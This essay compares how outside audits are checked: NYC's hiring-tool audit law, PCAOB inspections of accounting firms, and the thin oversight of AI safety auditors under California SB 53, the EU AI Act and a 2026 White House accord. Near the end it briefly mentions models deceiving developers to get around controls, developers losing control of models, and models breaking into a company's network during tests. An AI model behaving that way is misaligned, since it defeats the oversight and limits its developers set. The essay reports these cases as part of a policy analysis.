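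### Why nobody can count the violations

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the searches had missed anything.

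| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

These numbers do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other factors, such as a manager's opinion. Two employers could rent the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how their hiring departments use it. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

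Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may believe that its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had an audit and decided not to publish the results. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

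The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers the law covered, which nobody outside the companies knows. Suppose it covered all 14 employers with New York jobs and a posted audit. If they were the only ones covered, compliance with the audit requirement was 100%. If 140 employers were covered, it was 10%, and if all 267 were, it was 5%. Some of the 14 may not have been covered, because employers sometimes publish audits they don't need. One employer in the study posted an audit along with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt.

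AI companies can have similar discretion under their own safety frameworks. For example, Google decided for itself whether its Deep Think update needed a new risk assessment.

The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may really produce so few low ratios, but an employer with a bad result had good reason not to publish it, because the figure could be used against the employer in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit could cost far more.

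The 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports, because some shared a report with other customers of the same vendor. The rules let employers pool their data, but Wright and colleagues interpret them as requiring each employer to publish its own report. On that reading, sharing a report departs from the rules, and outsiders could see this from the posted reports.

The study took place only about four months after the law came into force, and most of the employers it covered hire graduates of Cornell University. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The search also missed at least two audits, which employers supplied when the researchers contacted them.

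### Two reviews of the same companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

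DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that offers help with such audits, so both firms could gain business if employers expect stricter enforcement. However, their accounts agree on the main figures.

The 17 are only possible violations, and several could concern the same company, so they do not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. But the difference between one and 17 is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. A likely reason is that the department did not follow its own inspection procedure. It did not use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office about possible violations. The department's low count is therefore weak evidence that the companies complied.

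Even a perfect review of these 32 companies would have missed the most serious violations, in which a company used a covered tool and published no audit. All 32 were on the list because researchers at Cornell or the American Civil Liberties Union had found that they had published one.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find companies like that. Job applicants are poorly placed to complain because they rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

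The department replied that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had received few complaints and its review had missed most of the possible problems, so it probably would not have seen such evidence even if non-compliance were common.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve its handling of complaints, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and consult the technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources.

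It is unclear how much more the department could do under the present law. Wright and colleagues believed the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it could do so but rarely did. The department needs no special power to read audits that companies have posted, but without a right to demand records, it is harder to find out how a company uses an undisclosed tool.

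### Inspections of financial audits

Public companies in the US must have their accounts audited, and since the early 2000s a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected the auditors. It selects some of an accounting firm's completed audits and examines the work behind them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. This is closer to checking whether audits followed their protocols than anything in New York, where the city mostly looked at the summaries that employers had posted.

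The PCAOB lists the most significant deficiencies in Part I.A of each firm's inspection report. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* explains that in these cases the auditor did not obtain enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls. In its May 2026 report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that a company's accounts contain a material error. Likewise, an AI model may be safe even if its evaluators tested the wrong checkpoint.

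In the 2025 inspections, 8% of the audits that the PCAOB reviewed at the four largest firms had a Part I.A deficiency, including three of 64 at Deloitte and six of 64 at PwC. The rates at the next two firms were 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

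The combined rate for the four largest firms has changed a lot in a few years:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The latest fall may reflect better audits, but the PCAOB may also have changed its inspection methods or become more lenient. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the odds that the fall was due to random variation at 1 in 14,000. It argues that if the firms had found a way to improve so quickly, the PCAOB should be studying it so that others could learn from it, yet the PCAOB had said nothing of the kind. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that both the board and the inspection program had mostly been reconstituted.

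The PCAOB selects audits for inspection largely by risk and only some at random, so the deficiency rates are also not estimates for all of a firm's audits. Choosing the riskiest audits helps the regulator find problems, but it makes the rate depend on which audits are selected as well as on the quality of the work.

Suppose a firm carries out 200 risky audits a year, of which 30% are deficient, and 800 routine ones, of which 5% are deficient. That makes 100 deficient audits out of 1,000, or 10%. If inspectors review 48 risky audits and 16 routine ones, they can expect to find about 15 deficient audits among the 64, or 24%. If they review 32 of each the next year, they can expect to find about 11, or 17.5%. The published rate would fall by more than six percentage points even though the quality of the firm's work had not changed. A separate rate for randomly selected audits would avoid this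 problem, but it would be imprecise if inspectors selected only a few audits that way.

### Who inspects the auditors of advanced AI

None of the main schemes for advanced AI has an equivalent of the PCAOB:

| Scheme | Outside audit or evaluation | Who checks the outsiders' work |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Required every year for covered tools | A city department, mostly in response to complaints |
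| US public company accounts | Required every year | The PCAOB |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Not required | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators, with exceptions | Nobody routinely, though the European Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| White House Accord | Promised by six companies | A committee of each company's own board |

As passed in 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that falsely claimed to have completed its promised tests could therefore face penalties, but only if the attorney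 general found out, perhaps from an employee.

The law's incident reports are unlikely to help much with that. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but the definition covers only four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
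- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

If a model broke into another company's network during a test, as several did in 2026, the incident might not meet this definition if nobody was hurt. Less noticeable departures from a test protocol would not meet it.

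The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents from a model's provider and evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. If the Commission repeated an outside evaluator's test, it might find that the evaluator had made a mistake. But these powers are aimed at providers, and no official routinely inspects evaluators' files.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and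 a board committee that receives all the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the White House announced the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

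The companies have to hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor could use January to study a company's systems but could not yet say whether its controls met the minimum. The companies will also set these internal standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company met a standard that was too low.

The auditor's job is not entirely clear either. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, but the White House statement in December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditor is hired "to monitor model safety". A red-teaming firm could look for dangerous behavior in a model without checking whether the company's staff had run their own tests as described. A short review at the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels would probably also meet the December deadline,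 and a contract whose scope the two sides were still arguing about, like OpenAI's with Apollo, might too.

The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems the auditors find. This would be useful, since the Belfer Center found little public evidence of companies responding to outside findings. The committee could also ask the auditors how many tests they reran and which records the company refused to provide. But its members sit on the audited company's board, and they may lack the expertise to recognize a poor audit. Public companies in the US have audit committees that oversee their accountants in much the same way, and the PCAOB also inspects the accountants.
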